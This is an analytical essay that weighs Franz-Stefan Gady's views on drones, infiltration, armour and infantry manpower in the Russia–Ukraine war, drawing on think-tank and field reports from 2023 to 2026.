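In July and October 2025, Muzyka was most concerned about Rubicon, an elite Russian drone organisation. He wrote for Rochan Consulting that until the middle of that year, Russian drones had mostly attacked Ukrainian troops close to the front line. Rubicon targeted supply vehicles and the drone crews on whom Ukraine's defence depended, 10 to 20 km further back. By October, Ukraine was losing more logistics personnel and drone operators than infantry, although Muzyka stressed that few infantry remained.

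In Gady's example, soldiers who hold a trench until dark still need someone to reach them at night, and Rubicon attacked those movements. According to CSIS, whose researcher also visited in October 2025, vehicles could barely move within 15 km of the front, and infantry had to walk 10 to 15 km to their positions. At 3 km an hour, that takes three to five hours each way, so a relief party could not always get there and back during a June night, even if no drone found it.

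Analysts working remotely saw much the same thing that summer. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) concluded that Russian drones were likely achieving some of the effects of bombing the roads and depots just behind a front. The institute later traced the method from Russia's counteroffensive in its own Kursk region in early 2025 to Pokrovsk, a city in Donetsk Oblast. Russia took Pokrovsk after a 22-month campaign by cutting the defenders' supply routes.

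Muzyka wrote that Ukraine's defensive system was being worn down and that the gap was widening, but the Institute for the Study of War wrote in May 2026 that Rubicon's method had started to lose its effect in late 2025. It said Ukraine had been hunting Rubicon's operators since at least August and that rapid expansion had probably diluted their quality. Muzyka could easily have missed this in October, when the losses had not yet changed much at the front. He had also forecast that Ukraine's ability to hold ground would keep eroding unless it gained the means to strike deeper and disrupt the Russian rear. Ukraine acquired those means within months, so the improvement that followed doesn't refute his forecast.

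### Infiltration

Russia's main way of attacking in this period partly fits Gady's argument. According to the Institute for the Study of War, groups of one to three soldiers try to slip through the kill zone using cover and underground structures. Survivors gather at agreed points behind the Ukrainian positions until they have enough soldiers, usually a squad, to attack a strongpoint. As a result, Russian and Ukrainian positions are scattered and intermixed along the front.

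Muzyka adds that some Russian special-purpose troops crossed rear areas in civilian clothes and changed back into ordinary kit later. He also reports that drones delivered radios to groups that had already got through, so that the groups could use fresh frequencies and Ukraine would learn little from any radio it captured.

Infiltration is possible because drones don't see everything, but it also depends on how few defenders there are. In Muzyka's figures for autumn 2025, more than half of Russia's territorial gains came from two sectors, around Velyka Novosilka and Huliaipole, which accounted for only 17 percent of its recorded ground assaults. An average assault there gained about five times as much ground as one elsewhere. Drones searched for targets along the whole front, so surveillance alone can hardly explain the difference, and Muzyka pointed to thin Ukrainian lines.

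But infiltration is slow. Muzyka thought an operational breakthrough unlikely because the Russians could advance only as fast as people on foot or on motorbikes. The Kyiv Independent reported that Russian advances largely stalled in 2026, as Ukraine learned to counter infiltration. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces took an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of that year, excluding areas they had only infiltrated, compared with 9.76 in the same months of 2025.

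The transparent battlefield thesis explains fairly well why Russia attacked in groups of two or three. Garnier and Néron-Bancel (2024) suggest speaking of "transparencies" in the plural, because some things, such as a man in a cellar, are much harder to detect than others, such as a column of tanks.

### The return of armour

Tanks and carriers are therefore the harder test of Gady's findings, and in 2026 Ukraine began using them in attacks again. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukrainian armour reached points 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions in the Oleksandrivka direction in March, and two to five kilometres behind them in the Borova direction in May. The March advance was probably less dramatic than it sounds, because where positions are scattered, vehicles can drive a long way past the foremost one without fighting through 19 km of defences. Still, the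 institute believes Ukraine could not have brought armour this close to the Russian drones in 2025.

From late 2025, Ukraine intensified its attacks on Russian radars and air defences, which let its drones fly deeper. It followed these with mid-range strikes. In May 2026, Ukrainian drones were hitting tanker trucks on the roads around Mariupol, more than 100 km from the front, and Russian sources reported attacks on the coastal highway at over 160 km. One of the new weapons was the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of about 150 km. Russian military bloggers said jamming didn't stop it, and credited its artificial intelligence and Starlink satellite connection.

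Closer to the front line, Ukrainian units attacked Russian drone crews and launch sites and shot down more of the drones already flying. One Russian blogger claimed that in February Ukraine had put 300 to 400 drones at once over a small sector 20 km deep. That number may be too high, but it illustrates how Ukraine massed its drones. If Ukraine killed enough pilots and shot down enough drones, Russia would struggle for a while to see or hit Ukrainian armour. SpaceX helped by cutting Russian forces off from Starlink on 1 February, which forced Russian crews to use antennas that were easier to spot. But Ukraine had begun the operation by 29 January, so the cutoff cannot have made it possible.

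Muzyka had seen part of the opportunity the previous October, when he wrote that the Russians were advancing with so few people that a Ukrainian company or battalion could push them back a long way if it had support from drones, electronic warfare and artillery. Ukraine struggled, however, to hold what it gained. Lee reached a similar view after visiting the Zaporizhzhia, Donetsk and Kharkiv sectors. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Back from the Front* (2026), recorded in June, he said that Ukraine could now strike at operational depth and that successful armoured assaults later in the year would not surprise him.

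Lee's agreement with the Institute for the Study of War makes their shared conclusions somewhat more credible, because he had talked to commanders and weapons developers, while the institute worked mainly from published footage, official statements and Russian blogs. But they are not entirely independent, since the institute's sources for the strikes on trucks include posts by Lee. The footage it uses also tends to show drones that hit, because units have little reason to publish their misses, and the institute openly urges Ukraine's partners to send more support.

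Commanders in the hardest sectors were less optimistic. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) reports that Ukraine's 7th Corps, between Pokrovsk and Dobropillia, warned that Russia had the advantage there in infantry and drones. The Institute for the Study of War cited footage from the same corps, published that month, as evidence that Ukraine was destroying Russian launch sites. Both accounts can be true, since a Ukrainian presidential official who put the overall ratio at 1.3 Ukrainian strike drones to each Russian one acknowledged that Russia still had more in some places where it was concentrating its attacks.

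How well the transparent-battlefield thesis holds depends on the size of the attack. The institute estimated that the kill zone had grown to between 15 and 25 km by May 2026. A Hoover Institution essay puts it at 20 to 50 km and calls massed armour there suicidal. A column moving at 20 km an hour needs an hour to cross 20 km, six times the ten minutes Skibitsky gave it in 2023. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) counts the growing difficulty of manoeuvre among the signs that drones have transformed war. He also rejects the idea that drones make tanks and artillery redundant, so his view is closer to Gady's than the word "revolution" suggests.

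Gady was right that it was too early to rule out larger attacks, at least up to the size Ukraine managed in 2026, but his reasons have held up less well. In the essay, attackers mostly found their opportunity in darkness or fog, whereas the Ukrainians in 2026 had to create one by first destroying the enemy's drones and killing their operators. That opportunity lasts only until the enemy replaces them. Rubicon's best period, like that of HIMARS, lasted about a year, and one Russian blogger doubted that Russia could adapt to the Hornet within six to 12 months. As of May 2026, neither army had been able to mass troops or heavy equipment within 30 km of the front for an operational breakthrough.

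## Manpower, adaptation and Gady's view of technology in war

As long as neither army can mass troops, scattered infantrymen have to hold the front, so their age and fitness matter a great deal. In the July 2023 thread, reproduced by The War Zone, Gady described morale as high but added that "some force quality issues" were emerging because Ukraine was calling up older and less able-bodied men. He doesn't say whether he met these recruits himself or heard about them from their commanders.

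Reports from training bases support the observation. Harvard's Belfer Center collected media estimates that put the average age of Ukrainians training in Britain at "over 30" in February 2023 and at 33 to 34 by June. An October estimate, which also covered bases in Germany, was 35 or older.

In 2023 the Ukrainian army was asking more of its infantry just as it was recruiting men less able to do the work. Gady told the *Financial Times* that November that "Ukraine needs infantry in top physical shape" because the war had settled into small fights on foot in trench systems (Olearchyk, *Manpower Becomes Ukraine's Latest Challenge*, 2023). Brigades had largely stopped driving up to Russian positions that summer, so men had to walk there carrying their ammunition and water, and then fight.

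Officers interviewed for the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's desperate race to train more soldiers* said most of their new recruits were over 45. One acting company commander considered the older men neither morally nor physically ready. The army has since added a two-week "adaptation period" after basic training, which the Kyiv Independent watched in the 66th Mechanized Brigade. Two weeks are enough for a recruit to meet his commander and practise some drills, but not to make an older man much fitter.

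### A few men per kilometre

The later manpower figures come from Gady's colleagues and from journalists. In *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones*, Axe (2025) writes that after a 2025 trip, Lee and Kofman reported as few as six Ukrainian infantrymen per kilometre in some sectors. A battalion of several hundred would normally hold a kilometre. Axe puts the shortage at about 100,000 trained infantry across roughly 130 brigades, or about 770 per brigade.

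In 2026 Lee told ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* podcast that the average was probably five or six fighters per kilometre. Livingstone (2026) reported in *'We don't have infantry'* that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 km, or about one to two and a half per kilometre. All of these are rough estimates, but a density that was notably low in 2025 seems to have become ordinary within a year.

With so few men, commanders can hardly relieve anyone. Some brigades told Lee that their infantry spent at least three months in the most forward positions, and he heard of many stays of six or nine months and a few of more than a year. Lee also mentioned a study, cited by Ukraine's military ombudsman, which found that after 40 days soldiers lose much of their effectiveness and stop caring about their own survival. One infantryman who had recently walked 18 km to get out told Lee he had still been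 effective despite sleeping only a couple of hours a night.

Desertion makes the shortage worse. After his October 2025 trip, Muzyka wrote for Rochan Consulting that cases of absence without leave were still rising, although many soldiers eventually returned. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put the number absent at about 200,000, Livingstone reported. Because many return, not all of them should be counted as permanent losses. Muzyka also found that mobilisation was bringing in a respectable number of people each month but having no visible effect at the front, which he blamed on how the Ukrainian system was organised. The army also had to keep replacing specialists because of heavy losses among drone crews and supply troops.

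### What the infantry still does

Drones allow a thin line of infantry to hold because shooting is no longer most of the infantry's job. Lee says that a soldier who notices Russians approaching reports them by radio, and a drone team some distance back attacks them. Commanders often tell their men to hold fire until the enemy is within 20 or 30 metres, because a small Russian camera drone may be following the attackers. If a Ukrainian fires, the drone's pilot can see where the shot came from and call in attack drones or artillery. The next Ukrainian position may be a kilometre away, too far to help. The chief surgeon of the 7th Corps estimated that small arms caused only about 2 percent of its casualties.

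Drones sometimes miss people, however, and may not fly at all in bad weather. Six Russians got into the position of the infantryman Lee had interviewed, and the men inside had to fight them off with rifles. Two enemy soldiers with a radio can occupy an empty cellar, and somebody then has to go in and remove them. An army that wants to take ground likewise needs people to enter the position and stay in it.

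Maurin (2026), in *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, describes how much depends on how soldiers dig in. His volunteer platoon fought near Kotlyne, west of Pokrovsk, in January 2025. One position was an open trench 80 metres long. The platoon's first eight men there were out of action within 24 hours, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes. A few hundred metres away, six riflemen in two camouflaged holes held out for ten days against the same assault. A drone brought them ammunition and water, while other drones and artillery struck the attackers. The comparison suggests that drone support is worth much more to soldiers who know how to hide, though it isn't a clean test of skill because the Russians already knew where the trench was.

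### How an invention spreads

Small attack drones are one invention that spread from individual units to a whole army. Donations paid for many of them early on, and Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, notes that people sometimes speak of a "crowdfunding war". Some brigades set up their own workshops. The 3rd Assault Brigade's workshop, Killhouse, also trains pilots, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Ukraine's military overachieves*. Its staff modify factory-made drones, test them on site and send them to the front.

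The Ukrainian state then put several types of attack drone into mass production and greatly expanded pilot training during 2024, according to Jack Watling's RUSI study *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. Capaul (2025), in *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg*, cites defence ministry figures of about 1.3 million small drones produced and delivered in 2024. Ukraine also created a separate branch for unmanned forces, and in 2025 it introduced army corps, each commanding around five brigades. One corps has formed around the 3rd Assault Brigade. Lee says the corps are now trying to form their own drone regiments so that brigades can concentrate on the area near the front line.

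Ukraine's use of drones spread faster than its ability to command them. Lee found wide differences between the elite corps, which have well-developed staffs, and ordinary ones. Drone teams from the separate drone branch work in a corps commander's area without reporting to him, which causes friction. Muzyka admired the inventiveness of Ukrainian units but thought organisational and bureaucratic barriers kept their ideas from reaching the operational level, where commanders direct many brigades.

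Gady had heard soldiers complain in July 2023 about red tape and Soviet-style thinking. Western trainers described the same problems in War on the Rocks' *What the Ukrainian Armed Forces Need to Do to Win*. Younger officers wanted to abandon the old habits, but older ones attached to centralised planning resisted. Experienced sergeants were scarce, so senior officers had to count people and arrange meals during exercises, which left them less time to learn. Gady had thought the sergeants he met were excellent, and he may well have been right about them, but the trainers had worked with every part of the armed forces and had seen how few experienced sergeants there were.

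Access to training was uneven too. In *Why Ukrainian Soldiers Have to Learn to Fight on YouTube*, Schneider (2023) says he volunteered as a trainer because Ukrainian commanders had very few chances to attend NATO courses. Only brigades with a good school of their own could make up for that without waiting for lessons from elsewhere.

### Russia adapts, unevenly

In his July 2023 thread, Gady also described the Russians as "quite adaptable at the tactical level". They have often arrived at the same inventions as the Ukrainians. *Speed and Risk* (2026) opens in a workshop in central Ukraine, where a technician points to the hollow core of a fibre-optic drone's spool. He says his team puts electronics there, while the Russians fill the space with explosives.

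In Russia, by contrast, the state steers, produces and scales new weapons centrally, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which judges Russia to be ahead in some areas and Ukraine in others. Central control should make it easier to equip many units with the same weapon once leaders have chosen it. But they may choose late, and Lee thinks the Russians are slow to adapt in many cases. He points to an industry still built around large, old-fashioned defence companies.

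Lee says the Russian army also adopted the methods of Wagner, a mercenary group that treated infantry as expendable, and largely stopped training companies to fight as companies. Watling calls this maladaptation. Russian commanders became much better at finding and striking Ukrainian drone crews, but the badly trained infantry they relied on often failed to exploit the openings this created. A senior Ukrainian drone officer told Watling that the Russians still had the easier task because "they set out to kill while we must kill and save our people".

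### Skill and integration

Gady drew his best-known general conclusion from his late-2023 trip. In the *Foreign Policy* essay, in a passage preserved on Hypothesis, he wrote that new technology makes "individual soldierly virtues" even more important than in the past, naming discipline, synchronisation, physical fitness and a deep understanding of terrain and environment. The reasoning is that soldiers suffer the consequences of a mistake sooner when it is visible from above. A soldier who lights a cigarette or walks across a field at the wrong hour may reveal the position of everyone near him.

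Gady also wrote in July 2023 that more tanks, missiles and air defence would be important for sustaining the war but probably not decisive at the tactical level unless Ukraine adapted and integrated them better. The following month, he told Keating (2023) in *Ukraine is Losing US Weapons on the Battlefield* that some observers had fallen for "tech optimism" by assuming that Ukrainians who quickly learned to operate Western vehicles would soon be able to fight as part of a combined arms force.

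Watling's 2025 study gives the best later evidence for both conclusions. It describes how a few unusually successful Ukrainian units attack over five to ten days. They first survey the sector, then cut off its supplies, then wear down the defenders, taking one or two days for each step. Then, in quick succession, FPV drones pin the surviving defenders in place, gunners suppress them, and the infantry goes in with armoured vehicles. Commanders like to begin the assault when the ground and a human body are at similar temperatures, because soldiers are then harder to see on thermal cameras.

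The order matters because the tools interfere with each other. Heavy jamming protects the assault from Russian drones but also disrupts Ukraine's own, so unguided artillery has to take over much of the work near the target. A unit with excellent drones but no gunners ready at that moment would have to choose between exposing its infantry and losing its own air support. Watling deliberately selected high performers, so his evidence shows what integration makes possible but little about the average brigade.

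Fitness is harder to assess. Lee heard of an assault force that had to cross three kilometres of open ground. The men left their packs and body armour behind and ran at about eight minutes a mile, each carrying only a rifle and a few magazines. Heavy drones brought the rest of their gear once they reached the forest. Few men of 50 could keep up that pace over that distance. Technology lightened the load and made speed more valuable, as Gady's claim would predict. But most infantrymen now spend months in a hole with hardly any room to exercise, where they mainly need patience and the ability to treat their own wounds.

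The weakest part of Gady's claim is its comparison with the past. Discipline and knowledge of terrain also mattered greatly in 1916, and he offers no measure to show that they matter more now. Russia's gains with poorly trained men also fit his claim poorly, although Watling thinks better infantry would have gained much more with the same drones and artillery.

### The books and the June 2026 interview

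In *Die Rückkehr des Krieges* (*The Return of War*), Gady (2024) says the guiding idea of his work is to connect the abstract with the concrete. He writes that when he estimates how many fighting vehicles Russia can build, he tries to remember that their purpose is to kill or wound people, or to threaten to. The contents page, as reproduced by Lehmanns, lists seven influences on how people fight: culture, doctrine, the structure of forces, geography, the domains of war, resources and technology. Technology comes last, though the order may not be a ranking.

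Berni reads that part of the book as a rejection of technological determinism, the belief that new weapons alone decide how wars go. Gady wants armed forces to buy a balanced mix of complementary weapons, and he warns against hoping that modern technology can make war quick, precise and nearly bloodless. The publisher's summary of *The Return of War* puts his position more absolutely, saying that human beings "will always occupy the central position in the conduct of war". That wording is about technology in general and does not mention AI or autonomous weapons.

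In a 2026 interview with Doringer, Gady said that military strength depends "above all" on how well trained the soldiers are. He thinks Russia lost its best troops in the first weeks of the invasion and has never made up for the lost training. But he expects Russia to be a more dangerous adversary after the war, because it can now build millions of drones a year and has tripled or quadrupled its missile production. A ceasefire would also give it a few years to retrain its army.

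Gady's next book also draws on Ukraine in its concern with long-range strikes. *Überfall* ("Surprise Attack"), which came out in May, imagines a war between Russia and NATO that reaches neutral Austria (Gady, 2026). SPARTANAT's *Franz-Stefan, the Russians are coming* (2026) describes a scenario in which Russia moves against the Baltic states and attacks Austrian railway stations and motorway bridges with drones, missiles and sabotage. The book applies lessons from Ukraine to a different war, so it isn't further evidence about the front.

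*Franz-Stefan Gady on Why It's so Hard to Judge Progress or Advantage* (Defense & Aerospace Report, 17 June 2026) also covers how the war will change the design of land vehicles and their use alongside drones, so Gady evidently expects armies to keep such vehicles.

Lee's account from the same year gives two reasons why progress is hard to measure in square kilometres. He asks to what extent Ukrainian infantrymen still hold ground if they let Russians walk past to avoid revealing themselves. Russian commanders under pressure to meet deadlines also sometimes send a man forward to film a flag in a village they don't control.

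### Are machines replacing soldiers?

Some analysts think Gady's emphasis on the soldier belongs to an earlier kind of war. Hinote and Ryan (2024) argue that a new technology occasionally disrupts how people start, fight and end wars, and that uncrewed systems appear to be such a technology. *The End of the Exposed Warfighter* (2026) challenges him more directly, arguing that logistics, cost and speed of replacement now govern war more than individual skill does. A soldier needs long training and constant supply, while a factory can replace a cheap machine almost at once, so the paper concludes that the side that keeps exposing people will lose a long war.

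Ukraine's drone figures are a reason to take this argument seriously. Its 1.3 million small drones in 2024 equal about three and a half a day for every kilometre of a 1,000 km front. Lee later counted five or six infantrymen per kilometre. Livingstone writes that Ukraine is in many cases replacing infantry with drones, ground robots, sensors and minefields. Capaul cites a 2025 estimate that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. *August in Ukraine* (Burke, 2026) reports a Ukrainian defence source's figure of 97.8 percent for Russian casualties.

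Burke, who visited Kyiv and Lviv in August 2026, was nevertheless convinced that people and older weapons such as tanks are still central. Analysts and senior officers told his group that ground troops and armoured vehicles remain the core of the force and that drones support them. Some experts told him that a modern tank can survive 10 to 20 hits from FPV drones. Burke quotes the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who said in 2024 that tanks were "largely useless now". Schmidt has an interest in this view because his company makes the Hornet attack drone.

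The casualty figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because they record only which weapon caused the wound. A drone crew may have found its target only because an infantryman reported it, or because the Russians had to come into the open to attack his position. Unmanned systems still depend on people. Gill and Matlack (2026), in *Supporting and integrating Ukraine's unmanned systems training into Europe's Security Architecture*, point out that Ukraine has trained tens of thousands of people to operate them, and that a system built today will be vulnerable to new countermeasures within six months. Skilled people have to notice those countermeasures and work out responses.

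Those who argue that machines can replace soldiers are right that machines now do most of the killing and much of the carrying, and that an army can hold a given stretch of front with far fewer infantrymen than before. Gady's general position still holds, but other armies would be mistaken to copy today's thin line. Watling argues that Ukraine used drones to compensate for failed recruitment, and that the weakened defences made Russian infiltration possible. The American Prospect warns that admiration for the drone war hides the harm done by a messy mobilisation. Lee thinks drones can make up for missing infantry better than they once could, but no brigade he had talked to thought it had enough infantry.
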